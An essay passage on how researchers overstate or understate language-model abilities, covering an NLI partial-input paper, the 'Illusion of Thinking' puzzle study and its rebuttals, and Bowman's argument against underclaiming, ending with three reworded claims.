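The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's 2022 paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, makes a flat claim about what NLI models do. The conclusion is more careful, describing partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs" that models "might not be leveraging critical context, but insufficient to prove that they don't."

In the title, "they don't" means that models don't ignore the context, but in the conclusion it means the opposite, that models don't use it. The conclusion is also about what a baseline can prove, so it would be true even if every NLI model ignored its premises.

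The word "can" causes a similar problem. The title says that models can ignore context, and the conclusion says that they can use it "quite effectively." Both are true of a model that uses the premise half the time. Srikanth and Rudinger had good reason to stress ability, because they were answering people who had dismissed such models as incapable of reasoning. A fair number of successes is enough to rebut that dismissal, but the title is true only if models use the context nearly always, and the paper reports success in "many, but not all, cases."

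Elazar and colleagues had some grounds for summarizing the paper as "No reliance" on artifacts, although they left out its qualifications. The paper's title suggests the same conclusion, and its results section states that the models "are not overgeneralizing on artifacts in the instance." In their own abstract, Elazar and colleagues call reliance "mainly data-dependent," while in an appendix table they list it as depending on both the data and the model. Their results fit both descriptions, since scores varied between datasets and, on MNLI, between models. Whether NLI models ignore context therefore depends on the dataset and the model, so a useful claim has to name both.

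### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers can also claim too much when a model fails. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily larger, and gave each model 25 attempts at each size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

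All the models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds."

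Lawsen (2025), who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One objection was clearly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had been marked down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles in a revised version of their paper, saying only that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. They pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle takes just 11 moves.

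Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space when listing their moves for the Tower of Hanoi, but this argument mostly failed. An early draft put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models write out the whole list at every step. After readers objected, Lawsen raised the limit to 12 or 13 disks and accepted that most models fail well before that. Lawsen then suggested that models stop before they reach the limit to keep their answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long." Stopping early can explain an unfinished list but not a wrong move. With about ten disks, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of roughly 1,000.

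Lawsen's third objection was that the test did not distinguish knowing a method from carrying it out. When asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data. A correct program shows that a model can produce the method, but the model may have memorized it.

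Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so output length was no longer a problem, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, it did much better than the models in the original study. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, and reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

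Solving the puzzle with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple pattern works when the boat holds four people. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 trips. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple pattern works. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that difficulty depends less on a puzzle's size than on how few solutions it has.

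A sudden collapse also doesn't have to mean that a model has reached the limit of its reasoning. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This model's accuracy collapses even though it is equally reliable at every step. Lawsen makes a similar calculation. The real models don't fit the table exactly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, so it must have made more errors per step as the puzzles grew. The table also can't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

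The models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi show that they could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text. To conclude that they lack general reasoning, we would also have to assume that anyone who can reason in general can write out hundreds of moves without a mistake, and few people could do that. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks," but their title does not limit the claim to such puzzles.

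### Claiming too little

Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, gave the name "underclaiming" to the habit of making models sound less capable than they are. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he accepts that hype is a serious problem but argues that researchers often overcorrect for it.

A common mistake is to use old failures as evidence about new models. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool the best reading systems of the time. The best one they studied scored 39 F1 on one of their altered test sets. A 2019 model scored 69, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current" systems. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers analyzing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. Readers of such papers end up comparing the successes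 of the newest models with the failures of older ones.

Another mistake is to read too much into test sets made of examples that some model got wrong. That model will score 0% on them however good it is, and similar models will also do badly. Where annotators disagree, even a careful person would score 0% on a set made only of examples where that person was outvoted.

People also overstate what theoretical arguments show. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" is a relation between language and the world outside it. But on that definition, the argument implies nothing about tasks that involve only text, such as translation or NLI. Later papers still cited it as if it had shown that models do such tasks by exploiting biased patterns.

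Bowman thinks underclaiming is dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who say the system doesn't understand language. It may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. Bowman therefore proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

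By this rule, anyone citing *The Illusion of Thinking* should add that it tested models from early 2025 and that much stronger ones now exist. Similarly, anyone citing BERT's failures on HANS should mention that GPT-4 later got nearly all of the word-overlap pairs right.

### Three sentences rewritten

The claim "NLI models can ignore context, but they don't" is too strong. The evidence supports something more like "A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI correctly labeled 73% of 300 examples after a researcher rewrote the premise to change the label, but only 42% of those whose label changed from neutral to entailment." This version names the model and dataset and includes the worst result as well as the overall success rate.

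The claim that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" is also too strong. A weaker claim would be that reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, even when given the method. This describes what the models failed to do without giving a cause.

"Language models may be capable of some simple reasoning" was once a sensible claim, but it is now too weak. A better version is: "In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991, so at least some AI systems can find long and original chains of valid steps in mathematics." The proof justifies replacing "may" with "can" and removing "simple."
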